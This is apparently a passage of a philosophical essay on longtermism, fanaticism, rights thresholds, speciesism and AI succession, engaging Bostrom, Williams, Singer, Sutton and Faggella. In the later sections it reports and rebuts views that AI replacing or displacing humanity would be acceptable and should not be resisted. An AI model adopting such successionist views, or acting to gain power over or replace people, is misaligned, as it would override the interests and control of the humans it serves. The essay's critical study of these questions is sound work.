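Someone who lets a dentist drill her tooth accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later. Rawls objected that utilitarians treat a whole society like this patient. He argued that they fail to take seriously the distinction between persons, because they subtract one person's loss from another's gain as if the same person had both. Nozick similarly argued that a society is made up of different people with their own lives, and that no larger being bears the sacrifice and enjoys the benefit. If the valley's farmers die for the sake of 10²⁴ others, no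 later benefit to those others compensates the farmers.

A utilitarian can reply that most public decisions leave somebody worse off. A city that closes a street to build a hospital may ruin a shopkeeper, and the patients' recovery doesn't compensate him. Rawls allowed some such decisions, but he wanted a justification that each person could accept, including whoever does worst.

Some philosophers go further and refuse to add up different people's claims at all. They compare the farmer who would lose her life with each future person separately, so the number of future people doesn't matter. Others add up only claims that are close enough in strength to the strongest claim on the other side, so many broken legs might outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with both views, and that its defenders would do better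 to argue against them than to accommodate them.

Greaves and MacAskill argue against refusing to add up tiny benefits to many people. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make almost no difference to any particular stranger, yet they think people in such cases can have a duty to act, because tiny benefits to millions add up. In a footnote, they concede that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. This is a big concession, because the valley's residents are identified people. Tiny benefits may outweigh the trouble of walking to a polling station, and so support a duty to vote, but a further argument is needed to show that they can outweigh a farmer's life.

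### Very small chances

Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it ranks a minute chance of a vast good above the certainty of a modest one. Masrani (2020), in *Against longtermism*, complains that by "fiddling with the numbers" people can use such reasoning to defeat the case for funding any charity. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the largest possible future tends to dominate the calculation. Even a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds about 10³² expected lives, so the probabilities one assigns to smaller futures make little difference.

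Fanaticism is hard to avoid, though. Suppose you are certain to save a thousand people, and someone offers to multiply that number by ten if you accept a 99.9 percent chance of success. You would probably agree. She then offers to multiply the number by ten again if you cut your current chance by another 0.1 percent, which looks just as good. After ten thousand such trades, your chance of saving anyone is below one in 20,000. To avoid this, you must at some point refuse to save ten times as many people because of a tiny extra risk, which also seems wrong. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who studied this paradox, call that attitude timidity.

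Greaves and MacAskill also deny that their case depends on tiny probabilities. They estimate that carefully spending a billion dollars on AI safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000, which is not an absurdly small chance for a government to act on. A donor who gives $10,000 of that billion reduces the risk by only one in ten billion. They admit that probabilities this small might be a problem for individuals, but tentatively conclude that the case for longtermism survives.

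Someone who proposes to sacrifice people to raise the chance of a great future by one in a trillion would also have to know that killing them doesn't lower it by two in a trillion. The killings might start a war, or one of the dead might have been about to find a flaw in the minds' design. Records of fires show that fire engines help, but nobody has evidence that could show whether such a small effect is good or bad. *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad, 2021) suggests that the option that is best for the long-term future may be the best option overall in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose.

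This doesn't settle every case. In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a US president who learns that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon. The lunatic has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity, and nobody can find him. Bombing all of Germany would kill about 83 million people. But if 10¹⁴ people will live in the future as long as humanity survives, removing the risk saves 100 million lives in expectation, so by Bostrom's reasoning the president should bomb. Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking that reasoning literally as a guide to policy.

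### Where rights give way

Most people would say that the inhabitants of Germany have a right not to be killed, so the president may not bomb it. Few of them think this right holds whatever the consequences. According to threshold deontology, rights forbid harming people for a greater good unless enough is at stake. For example, you might not be allowed to kill one person to save five, but be allowed to do it to save a thousand.

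It is hard to say where the threshold lies. If it is a thousand lives, defenders have to explain why 999 is too few. A fixed threshold also creates strange incentives. If 999 hostages were in danger, a rescuer could add one more person to the group and then be free to kill to save them. Defenders can reply, as Buchanan did about moral status, that a boundary can be real even if it is vague. They can also let the threshold depend on the act, so that much more must be at stake to justify killing than to justify breaking a promise.

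A vague threshold is tolerable when the possible benefits are of ordinary size. Suppose instead that the benefit is a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²⁴ good lives, which is worth a trillion lives. If the threshold is a million lives for each person killed, a thousand times stricter than the figure McMahan used, the government may kill a million people for that chance, far more than the nine thousand who live in the valley. Raising the threshold to a billion would protect most of the residents, but a large enough estimate of the future population would remove that protection.

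A better defence is to count only the harms that the killing would prevent, not the lives it would create. A thousand hostages will die if nobody acts, whereas the minds in the valley will merely not exist. This rule also protects the Germans. A one-in-a-million chance that the lunatic's weapon kills the eight billion people now alive amounts to eight thousand expected deaths, while the bombing would kill 83 million. But the rule also implies that preventing the absence of all later generations can never justify violating a right, which people who think extinction would be much worse than eight billion deaths may find hard to accept.

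### What Greaves and MacAskill allow

Greaves and MacAskill want to persuade people who believe in rights as well as utilitarians, so they offer a separate argument about what we ought to do:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side constraint is in the way, and the cost to oneself is comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.
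3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

They have already argued that such options are close to the best for the far future, so we ought to choose based on far-future effects. They mean decisions about where to give money, what career to follow and how a society spends its resources. Even their central comparison of benefits counts only what we can do for the far future "without net near-future harm".

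Strong longtermists openly recommend a large sacrifice of present lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, so a billion dollars would save 250,000 people. Spending the same money on AI safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that would save 80,000 of them in expectation, so the nets would do more good. If we also count 10¹⁴ future lives, it would save a billion, and AI safety would do far more good. A donor who follows this reasoning leaves more present people to die than she can expect to save, even though she probably violates nobody's rights. Most rights theorists think that people dying of malaria have no right to her particular donation.

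In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments for longtermism establish only a minimal version of it. They reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive version is plausible.

In another footnote, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether their argument could justify atrocities, such as the use of the guillotine in revolutionary France. They give two reasons to think not. First, constraints against such acts are plausibly absolute or nearly so, or at least cannot be overridden by good expected results alone. Second, there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

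The second reason is true of France but unreliable as a safeguard. If the peaceful route to a future of 10²⁴ lives were less likely to succeed by one in a trillion, choosing it would mean a trillion fewer lives in expectation. Only someone who has already decided not to maximize can call that a similar amount of good. The safeguard therefore has to rest mainly on the first reason, and the footnote doesn't specify what besides expected good would override such a constraint. But a person can consistently choose where to donate based on the far future and still think it irrelevant to whether she may shoot a farmer.

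*In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity*, a blog essay, calls the first premise "extremely modest", since moderate deontologists already let even the most serious constraints give way when enough is at stake. This makes the premise easier to accept, but a moderate deontologist who believes 10²⁴ future lives are at stake then can't rely on the phrase "no serious side constraint" to protect anyone.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen thinks there are strong grounds for denying that high stakes make constraints and personal prerogatives insignificant. He also uses the non-identity problem to question whether we have a duty to improve a future whose inhabitants will owe their existence to our choices. Greaves and MacAskill answer that climate policy also affects who will be born, yet governments clearly ought to fight climate change. But as with Ana and the coal, that duty might rest on future people's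 rights, and people who never exist have no rights for us to violate.

### Judging by the interests of people now alive

More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026) applies the opposite standard in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considering only the interests of people who already exist. He asks when launching an AI far more capable than any human would be best for them. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine.

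In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If the risk of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

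That compares launching now with never launching. If safety research can reduce the risk, it may be better to wait, but about 2.5 percent of people die each year in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Under Bostrom's formula, it is then best to wait a little over nine years and launch at a risk of about 19 percent. Another year of research would lower the risk by about two more percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would die who would otherwise have survived the launch. By the standard of *Astronomical Waste*, launching at that point would be reckless, since reducing the risk by a single percentage point is worth millions of years of delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care about their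 own survival should accept larger ones.

Bostrom hasn't necessarily changed his mind. He wrote in 2003 that anyone concerned only with existing people would have to balance safety against speed, and the newer paper leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He also says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, though he sums up their practical implications as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to pause before using it fully. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

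Counting only present people doesn't protect each of them. A hundred people with 40 years left each have 4,000 years between them. If a launch killed 97 of them and gave the other three 1,400 years each, the total would rise to 4,200. Bostrom notes that we can read his risk figure as the expected fraction of people who die, so this launch is also worthwhile under the simple model. Rawls's complaint applies again, because the survivors' extra years don't benefit the 97. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people would do better to wait. Unlike a heart patient offered an operation, a healthy twenty-year-old can't refuse a launch.

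The paper does not support replacement, however. Bostrom sets aside the possibility of digital minds with moral status, so a superintelligence matters in his models only for its effects on humans. If it killed everyone and then built a happy civilization of its own, the launch would count as a complete failure.

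## Whether preferring human beings is a prejudice

Some people think a civilization of machines would be no consolation for the loss of humanity, however good the machines' lives were. Critics call this attitude speciesism.

### The charge

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism", though Philosophy Now's *Further Animal Liberation* notes that he credits it to Richard Ryder. Singer defined speciesism as a "prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species and against others. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, he argues that we commonly discount the interests of animals that can feel merely because they are not human, much as racists and sexists discount the interests of other people.

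Singer wants comparable interests to count equally, which doesn't mean treating everyone alike. A pig, for example, has no use for a vote. He also thinks it is more serious to kill a person than a mouse, because persons are aware of themselves as beings with a future. Someone who eats pork can therefore try to defend herself by listing what pigs can't do. That defense isn't available to someone who prefers human beings to the million minds in the valley, because the minds can do everything we can. If she would let a hundred of them die to save one farmer, the only reason she can give is that he is human.

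Preferring human beings can be a prejudice only if their successors can feel. A farmer who refuses to give up her land to a machine that feels nothing is no more prejudiced than if she refused to give it to a tractor.

### Larry Page and Elon Musk

In April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had once asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said that Page answered that this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", and that Page called him a speciesist when Musk said that was insane.

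Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told", and the physicist Max Tegmark corroborates part of it. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), he describes hearing Musk and Page argue at a party, where Page accused Musk of being "specieist" for looking down on life made of silicon. By Tegmark's account, Page said that digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. That is much milder than saying it would be fine for everyone to die. The harsher remark comes from Musk's memory of a private conversation, which he repeated in a lawsuit where it helped his case.

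Rejecting speciesism doesn't commit anyone to the harsher remark. Eight billion people have an interest in staying alive, and under Singer's principle those interests count in full. The mere survival of artificial intelligence, which might not feel anything, would not outweigh them.

### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The English philosopher Bernard Williams replied to Singer in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), an essay published after his death. He argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings could matter a lot or a little. Renaissance writers thought we mattered greatly, either as the finest of God's creatures or as the most wretchedly fallen, and Bertrand Russell lamented how little we mattered. Williams thinks they all made the mistake of assuming such a point of view. Human beings are important *to us*, and he thinks that is reason enough for firefighters to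 enter a burning building when they hear there are people inside.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines deserve the future because they rank higher in some cosmic scheme. If humans have no special importance to the universe, machines have none either. Williams also doubts that anyone can say it is *simply better* for intelligence and culture to flourish. We prize these things, but the variety of insects is just as amazing.

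Williams's argument that critics of human privilege assume a cosmic point of view is a weaker reply to Singer. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of notes on the essay, objects that these critics need not assume one. A pig's pain is bad for the pig, and people can object to ignoring it without appealing to a cosmic point of view.

Williams ends with a story about aliens who are intelligent, fair-minded and kind. They have run peaceful societies for much longer than we have, and have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble. So they offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some other peculiarities. Some people collaborate, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams then supposes that the aliens decide we are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us.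 People who regard loyalty to their species as a prejudice might agree to be removed. If they were reluctant, Williams doesn't see how they could be sure their reluctance wasn't more of the same prejudice. He thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

He wants the story to show that loyalty to our species is an ethical idea we already have. We seldom notice it because no other creature on Earth can appeal to loyalty to its own species.

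But a farmer can object to being killed without appealing to loyalty to his species. He can say that nobody may kill people who threaten no one, a principle the aliens could accept and that would protect them too. Williams's dilemma is most awkward for utilitarians, whose theory is not founded on such a principle. Loyalty would matter more if the aliens violated nobody's rights. Suppose they only made their own way of life so attractive that after two centuries nobody lived as we do now. The last traditional villagers could not complain that their rights had been violated, but they might still think their neighbours had given up something they should have kept.

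### Singer's and Savulescu's replies

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer's answer to Williams's question: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever find no alternative to removing us, but says that if one did, we should set aside our tribal instincts and accept the verdict. He took the same position in Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023). When the economist Tyler Cowen said he didn't know any utilitarian who would fight alongside the aliens, Singer replied that he would, provided they were wiser than us and gave full weight to human interests.

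Singer is right that one's own side can be wrong. A German who helped the Allies in 1944 was right to betray his country. Williams could reply that this man was still loyal to humanity, while someone who sides with the aliens is not. But the German didn't need to belong to a larger group to see that murder was wrong. Singer's answer is weak for a different reason, because it treats removing people as right whenever doing so raises the total. Unlike the German, who was trying to stop mass killing, Singer's collaborator would be helping with it.

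Singer and Williams also disagree about impartiality. Utilitarians often test our sympathies against those of an ideal observer, who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams says that anyone who really took in all that suffering for a moment would want to annihilate the planet. Singer answers that the observer would take in happiness as well, and so does Savulescu, who proposed procreative beneficence. Grau replies that an observer at all like us would be too tormented for other people's pleasures to help. He may be right about the torment, but a nurse in an emergency ward can judge correctly who needs a doctor first, even though she would collapse if she felt every patient's pain.

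Savulescu thinks that what matters is being a person, with capacities such as rationality and self-awareness, and that being human depends only on chromosomes or on who can interbreed with whom. He asks us to imagine learning that half the people we know are made of silicon. We would probably not mind much, which suggests to him that species never mattered. He also changes Williams's example of the fire, arguing that we wouldn't send every engine in the city if the human beings inside were permanently unconscious.

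Savulescu favours the view that moral status rises by degrees, and he accepts that we might therefore have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". If a posthuman tried to kill someone for the sake of a better world, Savulescu would allow the victim to resist out of self-interest, even where morality might require the victim to die. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether the resisters could be *morally* justified.

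Grau has a good answer to the example of the silicon neighbours. When people call someone a human being, they usually mean the kind of creature they grow up with, marry and bury, not one with certain chromosomes, and the silicon neighbours would be of that kind. He notes that Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, also reads Williams as using more than a biological concept. This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, but it may be unwelcome to some who cite Williams against artificial successors. If sharing our life is what makes the neighbours human, then artificial minds who came to share it might in time be human too. Loyalty to humanity would then rule out sudden replacement by strangers more clearly than gradual replacement by artificial minds we had adopted as children.

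### Species and race

We would be appalled if a lifeguard said that he saved a white swimmer before a black one because the white man was "one of us". A lifeguard who saves a human being before an equally capable artificial mind could give the same reason, and Williams has to explain why it is any better in the second case.

Williams points out that racists rarely cite race alone as their reason. When someone challenges them, they claim that the people they mistreat are stupid or wicked, and these claims are false and self-serving. People who favour human beings don't rely on such claims. Savulescu replies that a racist could drop the claims too, and he is right that the racism would be no better without them. Williams grants that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

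Williams also observes that animals will never ask us to justify ourselves. The only question about pigs is how we should treat them, whereas a white man who thought this was the only question about black people would already be a racist. But artificial successors could ask us to justify ourselves, and might argue better than we do. Williams recognized this about his aliens, and said that anyone who thought their arrival raised only the question of how to treat *them* had seriously underestimated the problem. So this difference between speciesism and racism disappears when the other species is as clever as we are.

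Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, look instead at what makes other kinds of partiality acceptable. You may save your drowning brother before two strangers because your relationship with him is valuable, but sharing a race with someone doesn't justify saving him before two others. They suggest that a shared history might join human beings somewhat as it joins a family, since only humans took part in the history that gave us the capacities of persons. It might then be permissible to save a human being from a fire before an equally capable and benevolent extraterrestrial. They add that such reasons are very weak, and count only once we have met our duties to persons of every kind. They think you would have to save the extraterrestrial if the human being were permanently unconscious.

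Racists also appeal to shared history, but they have to leave most of it out, because people of every colour bred the crops, invented the numerals and developed the alphabets that everyone now uses. A preference for human beings in general does not require that omission. Artificial minds that learned from human writing would be a harder case, because they would have inherited much of that history without living through it.

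It also matters how much power a group has. Williams notices that people tend to condemn group loyalty in dominant groups and respect it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. A Basque who wants his grandchildren to speak Basque is not much like a white South African who wanted to keep the vote for whites. If successors governed the world, people who stood up for humanity would resemble the Basque. But while the successors are a few thousand minds in a building whose electricity we control, we are the dominant group, and we could use loyalty to humanity as an excuse to treat them as property. Loyalty looks more like racism when it goes beyond looking after one's own and leads people to deny others what they are owed.

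### Cohen on keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to keep humanity that doesn't depend on taking sides. In an essay published posthumously in 2011, he defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with two examples. If someone could build a finer pyramid only on the site of the Great Pyramid, Cohen's view gives us a reason to keep the old one. Similarly, a family might keep a battered dining table because a dead relative made it, even though they could buy a better one. Cohen thought human beings are worth preserving for both kinds of reason, because they have value of their own and because "they are us". He would not even want to remove all our faults, since he suspected that some of them, perhaps including envy, are part of what we cherish.

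A follower of Cohen can therefore admit that the million minds would be happier, wiser and more excellent than we are, and still refuse to exchange humanity for them. People usually suspect that this is only a bias towards whatever already exists. If the minds had come first, nobody would replace them with us. Cohen could agree, since his view implies that the minds should then be kept.

A pyramid lasts if people leave it alone, but humanity lasts only if people keep having children, because everyone now alive will die. To apply Cohen's view to humanity, we have to think of it as something like a forest, which can be a thousand years old even if none of its trees is that old. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't oblige any particular couple to have children.

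Cohen also allowed that the bias can be outweighed. If the new thing is good enough, we may make the exchange and mourn what we gave up. So on his view a replacement must be better than what it replaces by some margin, but he doesn't specify how large. Someone who expects 10²⁴ good lives will think the margin is met.

### Scheffler on what the present owes to the future

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks you to suppose that you will live a long life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He thinks many things you do now would come to seem less worth doing, even though your own life would be no shorter. A cancer researcher, for example, would have little reason to continue work that needs fifty years to produce results. Scheffler expects the same reaction if humanity became infertile, as in P. D. James's novel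 *The Children of Men*, where most people sink into apathy although nobody dies early.

Scheffler concludes that we depend on people who don't exist yet, because much of what we value makes sense only as part of something that will outlast us. This reverses the usual picture, in which present people make sacrifices for later ones. It is also a reply to the claim that ending human births would not harm the living. Even on a person-affecting view, a plan that took away the purpose of eight billion people's lives would seriously harm them.

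The philosopher Susan Wolf was less sure that people would lose heart. We already know that humanity will end some day, and we still write songs, so perhaps people facing an earlier end would find comforting each other and making music as worthwhile as ever.

In Scheffler's asteroid case nobody is left, whereas replacement leaves successors. If they had no cells, they would have no use for the cancer researcher's work. A mathematician could leave them her unsolved problems, and might be delighted by how quickly they made progress. Replacement would be harder for a woman who teaches her grandchildren Welsh hymns, unless the successors wanted to sing them. Scheffler's argument is therefore strong against replacement by successors who have no interest in what we care about, but weaker if they would carry it on.

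### Panickssery's refusal

In *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery grants that a theory of value on which only biological human beings counted would be hard to defend. She opposes AI succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family to strangers with similar qualities, and she thinks this preference is part of her biology. If extinction were close to inevitable, she would agree that building a worthy AI successor made sense. But she rejects choosing extinction for the sake of a better successor.

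She would accept very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when apes slowly became human. She contrasts this with chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas grow clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet, leaving the chimpanzees with no descendants.

One reader answered that he has a built-in urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it, so having a preference by nature doesn't show that we should act on it. Another reader replied that the urge to hurt people wrecks our other aims, whereas we can love our families without giving up anything important. The first reader disagreed, because he also wants a world with many kinds of joyful minds, and a strong enough preference for humans would leave no room for them. He added that people can love beyond their kin, and might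 one day make beings who are easier to love than we are.

The first reader is right that the origin of a preference can't justify it, but Panickssery's argument may not depend on such a justification. She compares her view to preferring her own children, a preference that other parents have no reason to share. She expects most people to agree that everyone should be free to favour their own families, and that our species should go on existing. If they do, a government that replaced humanity would be overriding what most people want. A utilitarian who counted only the preferences of existing people would then oppose replacement too, even without sharing her attachment to humanity. Her argument is weaker against the few who want to be replaced, though they could presumably stop having children without requiring everyone else to do the same.

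### Declining, refusing and destroying

Suppose the government decides not to build the minds and keeps the valley for the farmers. Partiality easily supports this decision. Even the weak partiality that Pugh and colleagues allow may be enough, because unbuilt minds have no claims that would take priority. Only someone who thinks there is a powerful reason to create happy beings would need a stronger partiality to justify the decision.

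Now suppose the minds exist, and a drought leaves too little electricity for everyone. If the power can keep alive either forty hospital patients or forty minds in the valley, perhaps the government may choose the patients because they are human. That choice is much harder to defend if four thousand minds would die, and letting the minds die to keep an ice rink open would be indefensible. The government also has a special relationship with the minds because it made them. A father may favour his children over strangers, but that doesn't excuse starving a child he has adopted. People who feel strongly that humanity comes first therefore have a good reason not to create minds that would depend on them.

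Finally, suppose the minds have lived peacefully in a desert for ten years, on land and sunlight that nobody else uses. Parliament votes to erase them so that the future will belong to human beings. Loyalty can't justify this. It can justify saving your brother before two strangers, but not drowning two strangers to improve his prospects. Cohen's bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist would protect the minds as well as us. Even Williams, who thought we and the aliens might be too different to live together, suggested a non-aggression pact and living apart.

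The case would change if the minds were preparing to attack. People could then use force to stop them, but they could do the same to human attackers, and for the same reason.

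## The case made by advocates of AI succession

Panickssery wants her own kind to survive even if something better could replace it. Advocates of AI succession think the better successor should be allowed to replace humanity. These advocates differ considerably in what they want and in how calmly they accept human extinction.

### From *Mind Children* to the Worthy Successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its modern form in *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The machines would work for us for a while and then, like grown children, seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little of humanity had to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. In *Robot* (1999), he moved from prediction to advice, saying that we should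 give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on machines that learn by trial and error. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he says we can view AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", to be embraced with courage and pride. In 2015 he asked an audience to suppose that every precaution fails and AI kills us all, then asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In 2023 he said AI could displace us from existence and that we should not resist. He was milder in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that some forms of succession would be bad and that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Sutton can evidently contemplate extinction without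 much distress, but he doesn't propose it as a goal.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor". He defines this, according to an excerpt from a Wired article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, as a mind so powerful and wise that you would "gladly prefer" to let it, and not humanity, decide the future course of life. He would accept human extinction if the successor were worthy. He doesn't welcome every powerful AI, and his podcast sorts possible futures into ones we should prefer and ones we shouldn't.

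In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls the successionist view highly influential, noting that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, though their attendance is weak evidence that they agreed. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, also attended and spoke in favour of keeping AI as a tool. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson, which suggests that Faggella doesn't think his own view is popular.

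Over drinks, a biologist told a reporter that AI should work out how to merge people with machines and then direct both its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a large AI company thought it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Survival of that kind would do little for the people who had died.

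Vox also quotes Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. He has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". This is a weaker claim than the researcher's, because someone could hold it and still leave biological people alone.

### The next stage of the universe

In the interview with Patel, Sutton ranks AI among the great stages of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now designing minds. To turn this history into a case for succession, he needs something like the following:

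1. The universe develops in stages, and the later ones bring greater intelligence.
2. Artificial minds are the next stage.
3. We ought to help the next stage arrive.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. It is a clear example of a fault David Hume complained about in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how. Nobody feels obliged, for example, to hasten the later stage in which astronomers expect the last stars to burn out.

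Moravec drew a precedent from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's hypothesis that life began with clay crystals, whose role genes later took over. He thought that culture and machines were now taking over from genes. Even if Cairns-Smith was right, clay crystals, unlike people, had no interests that being replaced could harm.

Sutton would do better to treat the history as evidence. He could say that we already care about music, friendship and knowledge, that none of these existed before there were minds, and that more capable minds have generally produced more of them. We should then expect still more from minds more capable than ours. Hume could not object to this version, because it starts from values we already hold. But more capable minds also produced slave ships and battery cages. Judging by this record, the next stage could contain much more of what we value or of what we hate. To find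 out which, we would have to examine the particular minds being proposed.

Sutton thinks we will understand our AI successors because we will have designed them, whereas people have children without understanding how intelligence works. Patel was worried about power passing quickly to "entities we don't fully understand". For now his worry seems justified, since engineers train AI systems on enormous amounts of data and can't explain much of what results.

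Faggella told his New York audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, a flame that humanity carries for now. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry it further if it could. This is a good reason to care about whether machines can be conscious. But creating conscious machines doesn't require humanity to die out, and someone who thinks consciousness is so precious should be reluctant to end eight billion conscious lives.

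Vox replies, much as Williams did, that we are valuable *to us*. Faggella can answer that a conscious machine's life could be valuable to the machine.

### What will happen anyway

Sutton has another argument, which he thinks is close to certain:

1. No government or organization runs the whole world, and people don't agree on how it should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
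3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable. The second possibility need not involve replacing anyone, because great-grandchildren with implants that make them brilliant will still be our great-grandchildren.

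Patel accepts all four steps of Sutton's argument, but the first proves less than Sutton needs. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty that protects the ozone layer, although no world government forced them to. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. AI is harder to restrain because so much money and military power depend on it, so these examples show only that restraint is sometimes possible.

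The fourth step is more plausible between species than within them. The cleverest people in a country rarely run it, but gorillas survive only where human beings let them. As Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Sutton at a University of Toronto conference in 2023 that history contains almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That seems too optimistic, since the first settlers of New Zealand hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within about two centuries. But by Rifat's account, the speakers also agreed that cultures and individual decisions can change the course of technology, and if so, "inevitable" is too strong a word.

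Even if succession will come whatever we do, Sutton's advice not to resist it needs the further premise that we shouldn't resist what we can't ultimately prevent. But delay can be worth a great deal to the people who live through it. Doctors treat pneumonia in patients who will die of something else, and a murderer can't defend himself by saying that his victim would have died eventually.

An advocate could argue that since someone will build successors, careful people should do it first. Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is told of a job developing them. If he turns it down, it will go to a man who would pursue the research with much more zeal. Williams wanted to show that this doesn't obviously settle what George should do. But if George takes the job, his only reason is to slow the work down. A careful AI company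 that relies on the same reasoning can't also use it to justify hurrying.

Some predictions come true partly because people believe them. If depositors all expect a sound bank to fail, they can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Similarly, if each AI laboratory races because it thinks the others can't be stopped, that shared belief helps make stopping difficult.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why such ideas spread, suggests that people who build AI feel a painful conflict between their work and its dangers, and so are drawn to stories in which they are heroes on the right side of history and the future is good. The belief that succession is benign and unavoidable offers all of this. This may well explain some people's enthusiasm, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since someone could tell an equally plausible story about people who enjoy predicting disaster.

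### Mind children

The title of Moravec's *Mind Children* refers to an argument that Sutton also makes. AI systems will be our offspring, they argue, because we make them and they learn from us. Good parents don't treat their grown children as servants or dictate their goals, and they eventually leave them an inheritance. They conclude that we should let AI systems pursue their own goals and leave them the world.

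The first half of this case is quite persuasive. According to Rifat, Sutton thinks it would be wrong to keep powerful AI systems as slaves, and that we might sometimes regard them as citizens, though he excludes some systems, such as self-driving cars. If the minds in the valley can feel and reason, it is hard to see why their makers should own them. Sutton also points out that people with very different goals live together peacefully, so machines might not need exactly our goals. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a similar hope for "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different aims to their mutual benefit.

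But citizens must obey the law. A mother may not run her adult son's life, but the police may arrest him if he burns down a school. Treating AI systems as grown children would therefore mean giving them a place under the same laws as everyone else, with other people still living under those laws too. In the slides for an earlier talk, Sutton called "sharing power" the hard problem, and people who share power keep some of it.

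Parents can also leave their children only what the parents themselves own. A couple may give their daughter their house and savings, but not the house next door, however gifted she is. Likewise, the engineers in the valley could leave the new minds everything the engineers own, but they have no right to leave them the farms.

Sutton says it is our choice whether to see AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. If so, people may choose differently, and one person's choice doesn't make AI systems everyone's offspring, just as a man who adopts a child takes on duties to her without making his neighbours her parents.

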